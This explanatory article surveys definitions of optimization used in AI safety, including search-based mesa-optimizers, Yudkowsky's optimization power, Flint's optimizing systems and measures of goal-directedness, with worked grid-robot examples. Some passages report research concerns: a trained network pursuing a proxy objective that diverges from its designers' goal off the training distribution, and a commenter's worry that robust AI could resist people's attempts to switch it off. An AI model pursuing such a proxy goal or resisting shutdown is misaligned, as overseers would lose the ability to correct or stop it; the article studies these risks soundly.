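# Optimizers defined by their results and optimizers defined by internal search

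## Judging an optimizer by its results or by its workings

In mathematics and computer science, optimization means finding, among a set of allowed options, the one that does best on some measure, called the objective or objective function. A delivery firm that picks the shortest round trip for its vans is optimizing, with total distance as the objective. Writers on AI safety apply the word more widely, to natural selection, people and trained neural networks, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, distinguished a program that solves a computational optimization problem from a system that pushes its environment in a certain direction, as people do. Skalse believed that work on AI safety often confuses the two.

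Under an outcome-based definition, a system is an optimizer because of the states it brings about, regardless of how it works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed the search-based definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective it represents. Several outcome-based definitions exist, and they measure different things.

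None of these has won general acceptance. Dovetail, a research group that counts the search for an exact definition of optimization among its core problems, writes in *Defining optimization* that most people feel they know optimization when they see it, but that an exact definition has proved hard to find. It also warns that the terminology has not settled.

### Why judge by results

Outcome-based definitions were meant to cover anything that steers the world, including things without a mind. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence", so he explained his idea of optimization first. He judged a process by how far it moves the world towards states that rank high in its own order of preference. He cared little about the mechanism because the danger does not depend on it. If a machine's actions kill everyone, it does not matter whether the machine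 was really intelligent or merely mechanical. When a commenter pointed out that a car designer relies on a whole society's discoveries, Yudkowsky replied that he wrote of "optimization processes" partly to cover such joint efforts and partly to cover natural selection.

Results can also be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky added that describing something as an optimizer is justified only if it helps us predict better than a plain description would. For example, we can predict a coin that always lands heads without supposing that it has a goal.

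In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) wanted one account that covered both a computer solving an equation and a team of people building a house, since both seem to be optimizing. He looks at the whole physical system and asks whether it converges on a small set of states despite disturbance. He doesn't start by dividing the system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, because some systems, such as a tree growing towards its full size, have no such division.

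### Training, and why judge by workings

The search-based definition comes from machine learning and uses some of its terms. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Programmers choose an objective that scores the network's outputs, rather than setting the parameters by hand. A procedure called gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time, in the direction that improves the score.

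Flint illustrates gradient descent by calculating the square root of two, an example small enough to follow on paper. The objective is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the root. Suppose the first guess is x = 1. The slope there, given by 4x(x² − 2), is −4. The procedure multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.001, and subtracts the result from the guess, which gives 1.004. With repetition, the guess gets closer to the root, about 1.41421. Training a network works the same way, with millions or billions of parameters in place of x and a score over many examples in place of the formula.

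A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, through its fixed sequence of layers. In ordinary training, gradient descent changes the parameters only between passes. A network that controls something, such as a robot or a game character, serves as a policy, a rule that gives an action for each observation or history of observations. The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training examples come.

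Hubinger and colleagues asked when this procedure yields a network that is itself an optimizer, and what objective that network would have. They called the training process the base optimizer and coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that runs its own optimization process ("mesa" is a proposed opposite of "meta"). They worried that the network's objective might agree with the programmers' objective only on the training distribution. They imagined an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" bring the same reward. The two objectives lead to different behavior only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

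Daniel Filan questioned the need to define optimizers by their inner workings when he interviewed Evan Hubinger on his podcast, AXRP. Filan argued that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and that researchers could say little about what goes on inside networks, so behavior should be easier to reason about. Hubinger accepted the premise but answered that behavior in training does not give enough information, because a network that searches for ways to meet an objective and one that runs a bundle of rules of thumb may produce identical results on every training example and then act differently elsewhere. Which kind of network training produces depends on the biases of the training process, such as a bias towards simple networks. To work out whether such a bias favors optimizers, researchers first need to say what an optimizer consists of.

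Hubinger's reason for looking inside a system for search in particular was that when a system selects its output from a large space by some criterion, the criterion strongly influences the output, so it matters that people like the criterion. Some other internal arrangement could still give a network a goal just as firmly. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to the 2019 paper, where they assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives but add that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

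In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan imagined an engineer who trains a controller, a network that takes in a percept and returns an action. Unknown to the engineer, the controller chooses its actions by optimizing some metric that has so far stayed close to the reward. Once deployed, it might push the world into an unwelcome state. Filan wanted a test for optimizers that requires only the source code, partly so that nobody has to run a dangerous optimizer to find out that it is one. He rejected the idea that an optimizer is whatever one can predict only by assuming that it pursues an objective, because anyone with the code can compute the behavior step by step. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that did what he had asked for.

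### Optimized for something, optimizing for something

Much of the confusion about optimizers comes from mixing up a product with the process that made it. Yudkowsky used the example of a Toyota Corolla. It contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and only a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements would make a car. The designers had to find one of those arrangements, so the Corolla is optimized for driving, but it does no searching itself.

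Hubinger and colleagues use "purpose" for what a system is optimized to do and "goal" for what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but many have no goal. Gradient descent fits an image classifier to make few errors, for example, but the finished classifier does not generally search for anything. Flint judges systems by convergence rather than search, but also concludes that a network that identifies faces is an AI system and not an optimizing system. The two kinds of definition therefore agree on many cases.

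Human taste buds illustrate the difference. Fifty thousand years ago they led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries and often harmful, but taste buds still work the same way. This is what one would expect if natural selection optimized them for nutrition but they do not themselves optimize for it. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky extends the point to whole organisms, arguing that they carry out the adaptations selection gave them and do not aim at reproductive success as such.

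A system may also be an optimizer in both senses at once, with different objectives. Evolution selected human brains for the spread of their genes, and Hubinger and colleagues hold that those brains run their own optimization, towards ends that people care about more. Someone who decides not to have children may serve those ends very well and the spread of their genes very badly. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. In *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, a post written as thinking out loud, DragonGod (2023) holds that optimizing the whole world for one objective would take more computation than physics allows, and then asks how evolution nonetheless optimizes so single-mindedly. DragonGod suggests that the optimizing belongs mainly to the outer process of selection, and much less to the creatures or networks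 it selects.

### Two robots on a grid

A small invented example illustrates these distinctions. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a 5×5 grid and must reach the top right corner. It can move one square at a time, right, up, left or down. The shortest route takes eight moves, four right and four up. These moves can come in any order, so there are 70 shortest routes.

One version of the robot uses a stored table that lists a move for each of the 24 squares other than the goal. The move is "right" for every square in the first four columns and "up" for the squares in the last. The robot repeatedly looks up the square it is on and makes the listed move. It has no map, and nothing in it represents the corner as a goal.

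The other version runs a search program. It has a map of the grid with the goal marked. Before each move, it lists the squares within one step of its position, then those within two steps, and so on until the list includes the goal. It then traces the route back from the goal and makes the first move on that route. If several routes are equally short, it takes the one that goes right first.

Both robots travel four squares to the right and four up every time, and they would also make the same moves as each other from any of the other 23 starting squares. As long as the map and the goal stay the same, an observer who sees only the moves and the arrival cannot tell the robots apart. Timing them might help, since listing squares takes longer than reading one entry, but that would mean studying their workings, not just their results. Moving the goal or building a wall across the grid could make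 the robots behave differently.

The fact that the table robot's behavior fits the description "maximizes an objective" is also not evidence of search, because the description fits every system. In the economics paper *Boundedly-Rational vs. Optimization-Based Behavior*, Stahl (2014) proved that every well-defined behavioral rule can be interpreted as optimization. The simplest such interpretation, which Hubinger and colleagues describe, uses an objective that equals 1 when the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Any system, including the table robot or a brick, scores perfectly on an objective defined this way.

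A programmer may have worked out the table's route by hand, or a training process may have found it by trial and error. Either way, the search took place before the robot moved. The table robot is thus optimized for reaching the corner, but under the search-based definition it doesn't optimize for anything. Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation” would call what the robot with the map does direct optimization, because it computes a good answer on the spot, and the use of a stored, learned function amortized optimization.

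### Four combinations

A system either brings about some outcome reliably or does not, and it either searches internally or does not. That makes four possible combinations:

| | Searches internally | Does not search internally |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliably brings about the outcome** | An optimizer under both kinds of definition | An optimizer only under an outcome-based definition |
| **Does not reliably bring it about** | An optimizer only under the search-based definition | An optimizer under neither |

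What researchers can infer about a network depends on which real systems, if any, belong in each cell, and especially on whether the two mixed cells are empty. If nothing could reach an outcome reliably across a wide range of situations without searching for it, then anyone who saw a trained network do so could infer that it contained a mesa-optimizer without inspecting its internals. If internal search always achieved what it searched for, then a researcher who found search inside a network and could read off its objective would know what outcome the network would push the world toward. If neither is true, evidence about a network's behavior is not enough on its own to support conclusions about its mechanism, or vice versa.

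Sorting systems into the table also requires an exact definition of "reliably", because a robot that moves at random will eventually reach the corner too. The other two stand out because chance would seldom do as well in eight moves.

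## Measuring optimization by how improbable the outcome is

One way to make "reliably" exact is to ask what share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a system reached. *Measuring Optimization Power* turns this share into a score. First, list the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's preferences. Then count the outcome that came about, together with every other outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The optimization power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the result:

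OP(x) = −log₂( N(x) / N )

Here x is the outcome reached, N(x) is the number of possible outcomes at least as good as x, and N is the number of all possible outcomes. Each extra bit means that the fraction of possible outcomes at least as good as x is half as large.

For the robots on the grid, the outcomes are the 25 squares, ranked by how few moves they are from the goal. No other square is as good as the goal, so a robot that reaches it scores log₂ 25, about 4.64 bits. A robot that breaks down one square short scores log₂(25/3), about 3.06 bits, because three squares are at least that good. A robot that never leaves the starting corner scores zero. The table robot and the search robot both score 4.64 bits because the formula doesn't depend on how a robot chose its moves.

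Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the shares quickly become tiny. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let the scores for separate achievements be added together. If two robots on two separate grids both reach their goals, they have reached one of 625 joint outcomes, which scores 9.29 bits, twice the 4.64 bits for one robot.

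### The ranking and the list of outcomes

The formula doesn't include a rule for choosing the ranking. Suppose 30 coin flips give an irregular string of heads and tails. There are about a billion possible strings, so a mind that wanted exactly this one would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Similarly, a robot that never moves gets the full 4.64 bits if someone decides it likes its starting square best.

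Yudkowsky's requirement that talk of optimization must improve predictions guards against this, once one counts the bits needed to describe the preferences. Specifying which of 25 squares a robot likes best takes 4.64 bits, and knowing this saves 4.64 bits when reporting where the robot ended up. A single run therefore gives no reason to suppose that the robot has a preference. Supposing one starts to save bits overall on the second run, provided that the robot ends in the same square and no simpler account predicts this equally well. Yudkowsky expected talk of optimization to predict better than a mechanical account when people can disturb a system enough to lose track of its steps but can still predict where it will end up.

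The score also depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose the map also shows 75 squares behind a wall that no robot can cross. There are now 100 squares, and the same trip to the same corner scores 6.64 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score seemed to depend more on the size of the problem than on anything else.

Weighting the outcomes by probability stops the score from depending on the squares behind the wall, which have probability zero because nothing can reach them. The score becomes minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the outcome would have been at least as good as x without the optimizer. But someone now has to specify what would have happened without the optimizer, and the choice of this baseline can change the score completely.

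### The choice of baseline

Suppose the grid slopes down towards the goal, so that a robot with its motors off rolls into the corner nine times out of ten. A robot that drives there now scores −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. If the slope is steep enough that a robot with its motors off always rolls into the corner, a robot that drives there scores zero. Its program and moves can be the same as on level ground, and the search robot still does all of its searching.

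Even on level ground, there are several reasonable baselines:

| What would have happened otherwise | Chance of ending at the goal | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is off and stays at the start | 0 | Infinite |
| It makes eight random moves | 70 in 65,536 | 9.87 |
| It is equally likely to end on any square | 1 in 25 | 4.64 |
| It rolls down a gentle slope | 9 in 10 | 0.15 |
| It rolls down a steep slope | Certain | 0 |

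The second row comes from counting plans. With four directions to choose from, there are 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, and 70 of them lead to the goal. Yudkowsky suggested that one could compare a plan with all possible plans instead of comparing an outcome with all possible outcomes. The third row describes a robot that wanders at random for a long time and stays where it is when it pushes against the edge. A robot that wanders until it reaches the goal and then stops is certain to get there eventually, so with that baseline the score is zero again.

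Someone who understands a robot completely, and so is never surprised by it, can still give it a high score. The score depends on a baseline, which is the probability of the outcome without the robot's efforts, and reading the robot's program adds no information about that. If a messy room, left alone, has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits, even if its owner knew beforehand that it would succeed. An experimenter could estimate the baseline by setting up the same messy room many times without the robot.

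Leaving the robot out is harder on the grid, where the outcome is the robot's own position. The baseline needs a substitute, such as a switched-off robot or one that moves at random. Choosing random moves already assumes that the robot's moves do the optimizing. So the score can measure an optimizer that someone has already identified, but it's much less useful for finding one. A baseline that removes an object can also give high scores to things few people would call optimizers, such as Filan's examples of a bottle cap and a liver.

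### Evidence and effort

Yudkowsky also interpreted the score as a measure of surprise, so a high score would be strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this to a common mistake with p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual result is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. If any optimizer would score at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, but it applies only to using the score to detect optimizers, and the score still measures how small a target the system hit.

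The score also ignores how many attempts a process needs and how much computing it does. Yudkowsky noted that people do consider this effort when they judge how impressive something is. Someone who sees that an obvious program solves many problems gives all the solutions together no more credit than writing the program deserves. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the machine still has to find good moves in every game. The formula gives the table robot 4.64 bits on every run, even though all the searching took place before the first run.

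Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, so he did not equate it with bits in a single domain. He offered the measure as an ideal standard for judging practical methods and did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. The score also does not measure whether the robot would still arrive if someone pushed it off course. Flint's definition is based on this robustness instead of improbability.

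### From rankings to utilities

A ranking shows which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, and this matters once a system takes risks. Suppose three outcomes are worth £0, £3 and £4, and the baseline makes them equally likely. Getting £3 for certain scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A coin flip between £0 and £4 scores 0 or 1.58 bits, for an average of 0.79. The gamble scores higher, although it pays only £2 on average.

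Later writers on AI alignment have tried to fix this by replacing the ranking with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. But utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every number or doubling every number doesn't change any preferences between gambles, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimization either.

One candidate measure counts utility upwards from the worst outcome and asks what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In the example, the £4 outcome supplies four sevenths of the total, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits. This score doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale. However, adding a £1,000 loss that has no chance of happening almost doubles the score to 1.58 bits, because the other outcomes are then worth £1,000, £1,003 and £1,004, and the best one supplies only about a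 third of the total. The differences between the real prizes then barely affect the score.

Another candidate turns utilities into probabilities, making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility then means minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for those probabilities. Unfortunately, the number of bits by which one action beats another is the difference in their expected utilities, so counting the prizes in pence instead of pounds gives a hundred times as many bits.

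Suppose a measure does not depend on the zero or unit of utility, changes continuously, equals zero when expected utility stays at its baseline level, and rises whenever expected utility rises. Suppose also that a gamble's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. These averages must rank gambles just as expected utility does, so the outcome scores must themselves be a utility function for the same preferences. The measure is then only expected utility, with its zero set at the baseline and a unit that someone has to choose.

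Dropping the averaging condition allows a measure closer to the original idea, which is the size of the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would raise expected utility at least as far as the system did. The size can be measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If only the goal square has any value and the baseline makes all 25 squares equally likely, then certain arrival scores 4.64 bits, as before, and a one-half chance of arrival scores 1.35 bits. These figures are for the new distribution relative to the baseline. Relative entropy is not symmetric, and in the other direction certain arrival scores infinitely many bits. The measure no longer depends on the unit of utility, and impossible outcomes no longer distort it, but it still needs a baseline and a set of preferences.

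One can also count programs instead of outcomes. A policy scores highly if every program that does at least as well is much more complex than a description of the goal and the surroundings the system expects. Complexity includes a program's length and the computing it needs. This measure makes it much harder to invent preferences afterwards, because a goal that lists everything the system does is about as complex as the policy itself. Both grid robots would score close to zero, since "go right, then up" is about as short as "reach the top right corner".

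### Predicting decisions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compared decisions instead of outcomes. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a system's decisions can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

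Their running example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, the method finds the most random behavior that achieves it, so a mouse that sometimes misses can still count as pursuing cheese. Of these behaviors, the one that best predicts the real mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, or about 0.28 bits, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

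Doubling the utilities leaves the list of behaviors unchanged, so the score stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues adapted their method from an older one for inferring a system's goals from its behavior. They point out that using utilities directly in the older method would make the same mouse look more goal-directed after the doubling.

On the level grid, a robot makes eight decisions with four options each. The most random way to always reach the corner is to choose among the 70 shortest routes with equal probability, which gives the robots' actual route a probability of 1 in 70. Random moves give it a probability of 1 in 65,536. The score is therefore log₂(65,536/70), or 9.87 bits. This matches the second row of the table because both use random moves as the baseline. On a slope so steep that every sequence of moves ends in the corner, the score is zero. This fits MacDermott and colleagues'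 proof that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function it has no way to affect.

Their measure therefore sets the baseline by a fixed rule. It also reduces the need to know the system's preferences, because researchers can supply a class of utility functions and use whichever predicts best. They still have to decide what counts as a decision, which options the system has and which utility functions to include. If the class is broad enough to include a function that rewards exactly the moves a robot makes, any robot with a fixed sequence of eight moves gets the maximum of 16 bits, even if it drives in circles.

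A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the measure only tests whether the mouse's results could be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that behavior that does worse than chance could get a negative score, but they left the sign out for simplicity. They tried the measure in small-scale experiments. The measure depends only on which decisions a system makes in which situations, so it can't be used to distinguish the table robot from the search robot either.

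## Optimizing systems as convergence to a target despite disturbance

If someone picks up either grid robot partway through its trip and puts it down on another square, it still reaches the corner, because the table has an entry for every square and the search program plans again before each move. Suppose a third robot plays back a fixed list of moves, four to the right and then four up. If nobody touches it, it reaches the corner and scores the same 4.64 bits as the others. But if someone moves it two squares to the left after its fourth move, it drives up the third column and stops two squares short of the goal. Flint's definition counts the first two robots as optimizing systems but not the third, because an optimizing system must still converge to its target after being disturbed.

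### The parts of the definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of states, the target configuration set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. The system must also keep moving towards the same target set despite perturbations, which are changes imposed on its state while it runs. The configuration space contains every state that the whole system could be in. For a robot that moves a ball, each state includes the robot, the ball and the ground, because Flint wants to study complete systems rather than an inert part moved from outside.

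Flint says that a system pushed over the edge of its basin "dies", and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its basin.

The same definition is easy to write in the notation of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. Let X be the configuration space and let f be the rule that gives the next state:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = f(xₜ)

The target set T lies inside the much larger basin B, which lies inside X. The system is an optimizing system for T if, from every starting state in B, the state either reaches T and stays there or gets ever closer to it. A perturbation replaces xₜ with another state x′, and the system then evolves from x′ according to the rule f.

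In this formulation, the clause about perturbations adds little. A reviewer of Flint's post pointed out that if x′ still lies in B, the system converges from x′ by the definition of B. Repeated disturbance is an exception. If someone returns a grid robot to its starting corner after every seventh move, it never reaches the target, even though each return leaves it inside the basin.

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system evolves towards from a wide range of starting points and stays near after a small disturbance. Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to this one. An attractor with a single state is a fixed point, and one that is a repeating loop of states is a limit cycle. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle, because its swing returns to the usual width after a light push. Flint's example of a limit cycle is a satellite in orbit, but this conflicts with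 his observation that a nudged satellite does not return to its old orbit. He also wasn't sure whether the theory covers systems that converge in some respects and not in others, such as a ball that settles at the bottom of a valley but can end up facing any way. The reviewer replied that such partial convergence is completely standard. Flint's contribution is therefore his use of existing mathematics.

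No real system stays in its target set forever, since batteries run down and everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power supply or adding a time limit to the definition.

### The square-root program

Flint's main example is the program that finds the square root of two. It repeats the gradient-descent step described earlier, with a step size of 0.001, until the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero.

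Suppose the estimate has climbed from 1 to 1.3 when someone uses a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing a running program, to overwrite it with 3. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916 and the one after is 2.840. The estimate keeps falling until it reaches about 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this to a variable they depend on. Flint first claimed that the final answer would match the undisturbed one in every digit, but conceded to a commenter that most numerical methods are not quite so stable.

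He also described the basin as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, it converges to −1.41421, the negative square root of two. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there with a wrong answer. At 25 the program overshoots by more each time, giving 25, −37.3, 170 and so on without limit. The program does reach the correct answer from any value between 0.01 and 15.

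Changes to the program's other variables have mixed effects. The program recalculates the slope at every step, so a slightly wrong slope causes only one bad step. A wrong step size does lasting damage. If someone changes it from 0.001 to 1, an estimate of 1 goes to 5 and then to −455. Flint accepts such weaknesses because his definition requires a system to withstand only some kinds of disturbance.

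### An older account based on feedback

Engineers knew about this kind of overshooting long before Flint wrote. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) explained purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which the gap between a machine's present state and its goal controls what the machine does next. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because it doesn't work towards a final state. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

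Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted continuous feedback with a snake's strike at a frog, which is probably too fast for the snake to correct once it starts. The robot with the fixed list of moves can't correct its course either. They also described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings ever wider until it misses, much as the square-root program does when it starts from 25. They saw a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

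Like Flint's account, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classifies objects by their behavior, not their internal structure. But it calls behavior purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which rules out a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint counts the ball and the valley together as a weak optimizing system.

### Builders, trees, billiard balls and satellites

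Flint's definition also covers people. He imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, food, beds, materials, a blueprint for a house, and instructions and incentives to build it. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders replace them the next day. The basin contains all the arrangements in which the builders are alive and the materials are usable. The target set contains the far fewer arrangements that include a finished house matching the blueprint.

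A tree is also an optimizing system. Flint imagines one in a sealed cube of space, 100 meters on each side, with soil and air. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has reached full size, and the basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. Cutting off a branch may change the tree's final shape, but the tree still grows to full size. It may recover even if someone cuts through the trunk at the base.

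By contrast, Flint excludes billiard balls rolling around a table, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. He also excludes a satellite, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

Whether something is an optimizing system always depends on the target someone chooses, so both of these verdicts can change with the target. Friction eventually stops every billiard ball, so the table does converge if the target is all the balls at rest, wherever they are. One reader of Flint's post noted that thin air gradually slows many satellites until they fall. If the target is burnt debris on the ground, such a satellite is an optimizing system, and any rockets that hold it in orbit are a disturbance. If the target is the original orbit, a satellite with rockets qualifies and the air is the disturbance.

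### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint does not treat optimization as all or nothing. He compares systems on three scales, which he calls robustness, duality and retargetability.

A system is more robust if it can absorb more kinds of disturbance, or larger ones. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed, but a barrier can stop it. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. But the robot also adds weaknesses, because flipping a single bit in its program might disable it.

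It isn't clear how to measure the size of a disturbance. Flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change, but it can stop a system from converging. One commenter argued that any interesting measure of size depends on already knowing which parts do the optimizing, and preferred to define optimizers by the computation they carry out.

Duality is how cleanly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly, but a tree does not. Flint expected highly dualistic systems to withstand changes to the part being optimized, such as the vase, but not to the part doing the optimizing, such as the robot. A commenter objected that a well-built AI would survive the loss of a server and would still seem to be the part that optimizes the rest of the world. Flint agreed that knowing a system's duality is not enough to tell whether it contains an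 AI.

A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different target without making it less robust. Changing the 2 in the square-root program's slope formula to a 3 makes it converge on the square root of three. No such change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley. To make a tree grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to alter the DNA in all its cells at once.

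The grid robots differ on this scale. If someone moves the goal mark on the search robot's map to the top left corner, the robot goes there. Sending the table robot there by the shortest routes takes at least 20 new table entries. This difference reflects how the robots work internally, but an observer who watches only undisturbed trips won't see it.

### Doing without the optimizer

Flint thinks that the question "which part is the optimizer?" often has no answer. Natural selection is a poor candidate for the tree's optimizer because it is not inside the cube and does not drive the growth of this particular tree. DNA is a better candidate, but it can do nothing without the rest of the cell, which depends on the tree for water and energy. Flint compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

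His definition therefore attributes optimization to whole systems. On the steep slope, the robot scored zero bits because it would have rolled into the corner anyway. But the robot and the slope together form an optimizing system, whether the motors are on or off.

A commenter proposed a way to apply the definition to individual objects. An object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for that task's target. A robot on level ground passes this test, but a robot on the steep slope fails because adding it does not make the difference. Like the measures of improbability, the proposal requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The commenter recognized that the test also counts too many objects. An accounting program passes, for example, because the program and a human accountant together converge on correct accounts.

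The same commenter used Flint's terms to restate a worry about AI. As AI systems come to withstand more kinds of disturbance, they may also withstand people's attempts to switch them off. If a system's target is not one that people wanted, people may then be unable to stop the system from reaching it. This argument doesn't depend on what goes on inside the AI. The commenter saw a drawback in leaving that out, because the definition gives no way to describe what a system is trying to do when it fails.

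### Programs that solve a problem in one step

Another commenter's biggest objection was that the definition requires optimization to happen over time. The slope of x² − 6x + 10 is 2x − 6, which is zero when x is 3, so a program that can do algebra finds the minimum in a single calculation. It has no running estimate to disturb, and if someone overwrites the answer with 7, the answer stays 7. Yet the program solves an optimization problem, and Flint set out to connect such programs with teams of people building houses.

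Flint asked why a definition shouldn't involve time. The commenter replied that the usual mathematical definition of an optimization problem doesn't mention time, so it would be surprising if time were essential.

One possible repair is to consider the state of the whole computer. The memory cell for the answer could start with any contents and would end up holding 3, so many starting states lead to a few final ones. But the program would still not correct a later change to the answer. If the programmer puts the calculation in an endless loop, the program restores the right answer on its next round and becomes an optimizing system, though it is no better at finding minima. The objection therefore succeeds against Flint's definition as an account of problem solving, because the definition picks out systems that correct errors.

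### Choosing what to count

Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin. On the level grid, the robot can start on any of 25 squares and ends on one, which again gives log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. Adding 100 switches to the robot that all return to "off" after every move would multiply the number of states in the basin by 2¹⁰⁰ without enlarging the target set. The score would rise to 104.64 bits, although the robot would be no better at reaching the corner.

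A commenter raised the general form of this problem, which is that anyone can add dummy dimensions to any system. The commenter also described a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero and seems to optimize more strongly when the variable is larger. Choosing the simplest description of each system might help, but people can disagree about which description is simplest.

Flint's insistence on physical states, down to the arrangement of atoms, does not remove the freedom to choose the configuration space. The obstacle, as another commenter pointed out, is the second law of thermodynamics. As a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, friction turns its motion into heat. Different starting positions lead to the same resting place, but the atoms of the ball and the ground end up moving slightly differently. If no heat escapes, there are at least as many detailed final states as starting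 states. The set of states shrinks only if one ignores the heat or lets it out of the system. Someone therefore has to decide which features of the system count, and the switches show how much can depend on that decision.

### Goals with no end point

Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because at any speed they would still try to go faster. Flint had noticed the same problem with a person working to make money, since their bank balance has no upper limit. Some commenters suggested replacing the target set with a utility function and looking for a robust tendency for utility to rise.

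Flint worried that every system would then qualify, since one can always invent preferences that fit what a system does. A commenter answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock, nothing else happens, so the only preferences that fit are complete indifference between states, which a rule could exclude. Flint came to think that a version with preferences was possible if it included a measure of how tightly the system's behavior is constrained. The measure would have to score indifference as zero, and it could not rely on the system settling at a peak, because a preference such as "as fast as possible" has no peak. He asked whether anyone knew of one.

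### Learning

The reviewer who discussed attractors thought the definition leaves out learning, an essential property of AI. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If this ability doesn't matter, bacteria that spread an infection and a climate that keeps warming belong in the same class as dangerous AI, although they call for very different solutions. The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, because Flint had offered only a tree.

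Flint agreed with a commenter that a galaxy collapsing into a large black hole would be an optimizing system under his definition, and said that the definition was not yet a good account of what an agent is.

Flint's terms can express some of what the reviewer wanted. Suppose someone places a beacon on any of the 25 squares, and the target is for the robot to end up on that square. If the robot explores until it finds the beacon, its basin includes every beacon position. The original table robot succeeds only when the beacon is in the top right corner. But a robot with a sensor that detects the beacon's position and a table of 600 moves, one for each pair of different robot and beacon squares, has the same basin as the explorer and stores nothing it learns for later use.

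## Bottle caps, livers, bowls and thermostats as test cases

### A bottle cap

Water stays in a capped bottle much longer than in an open one, where it can evaporate or spill. In 2018 Filan used this as a counterexample to definitions that call something an optimizer if some objective scores much higher than it would if the thing were absent or acted randomly. He counted Yudkowsky's definition among them, and credited the example to Abram Demski. If one open bottle in 1,024 would still be full after a month and every capped bottle would be, the cap scores 10 bits, more than twice as many as a robot that crosses the level grid. But Filan thought it wrong to say that the cap optimizes for anything. It is a rigid object, and its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues later used the cap to motivate their search-based definition.

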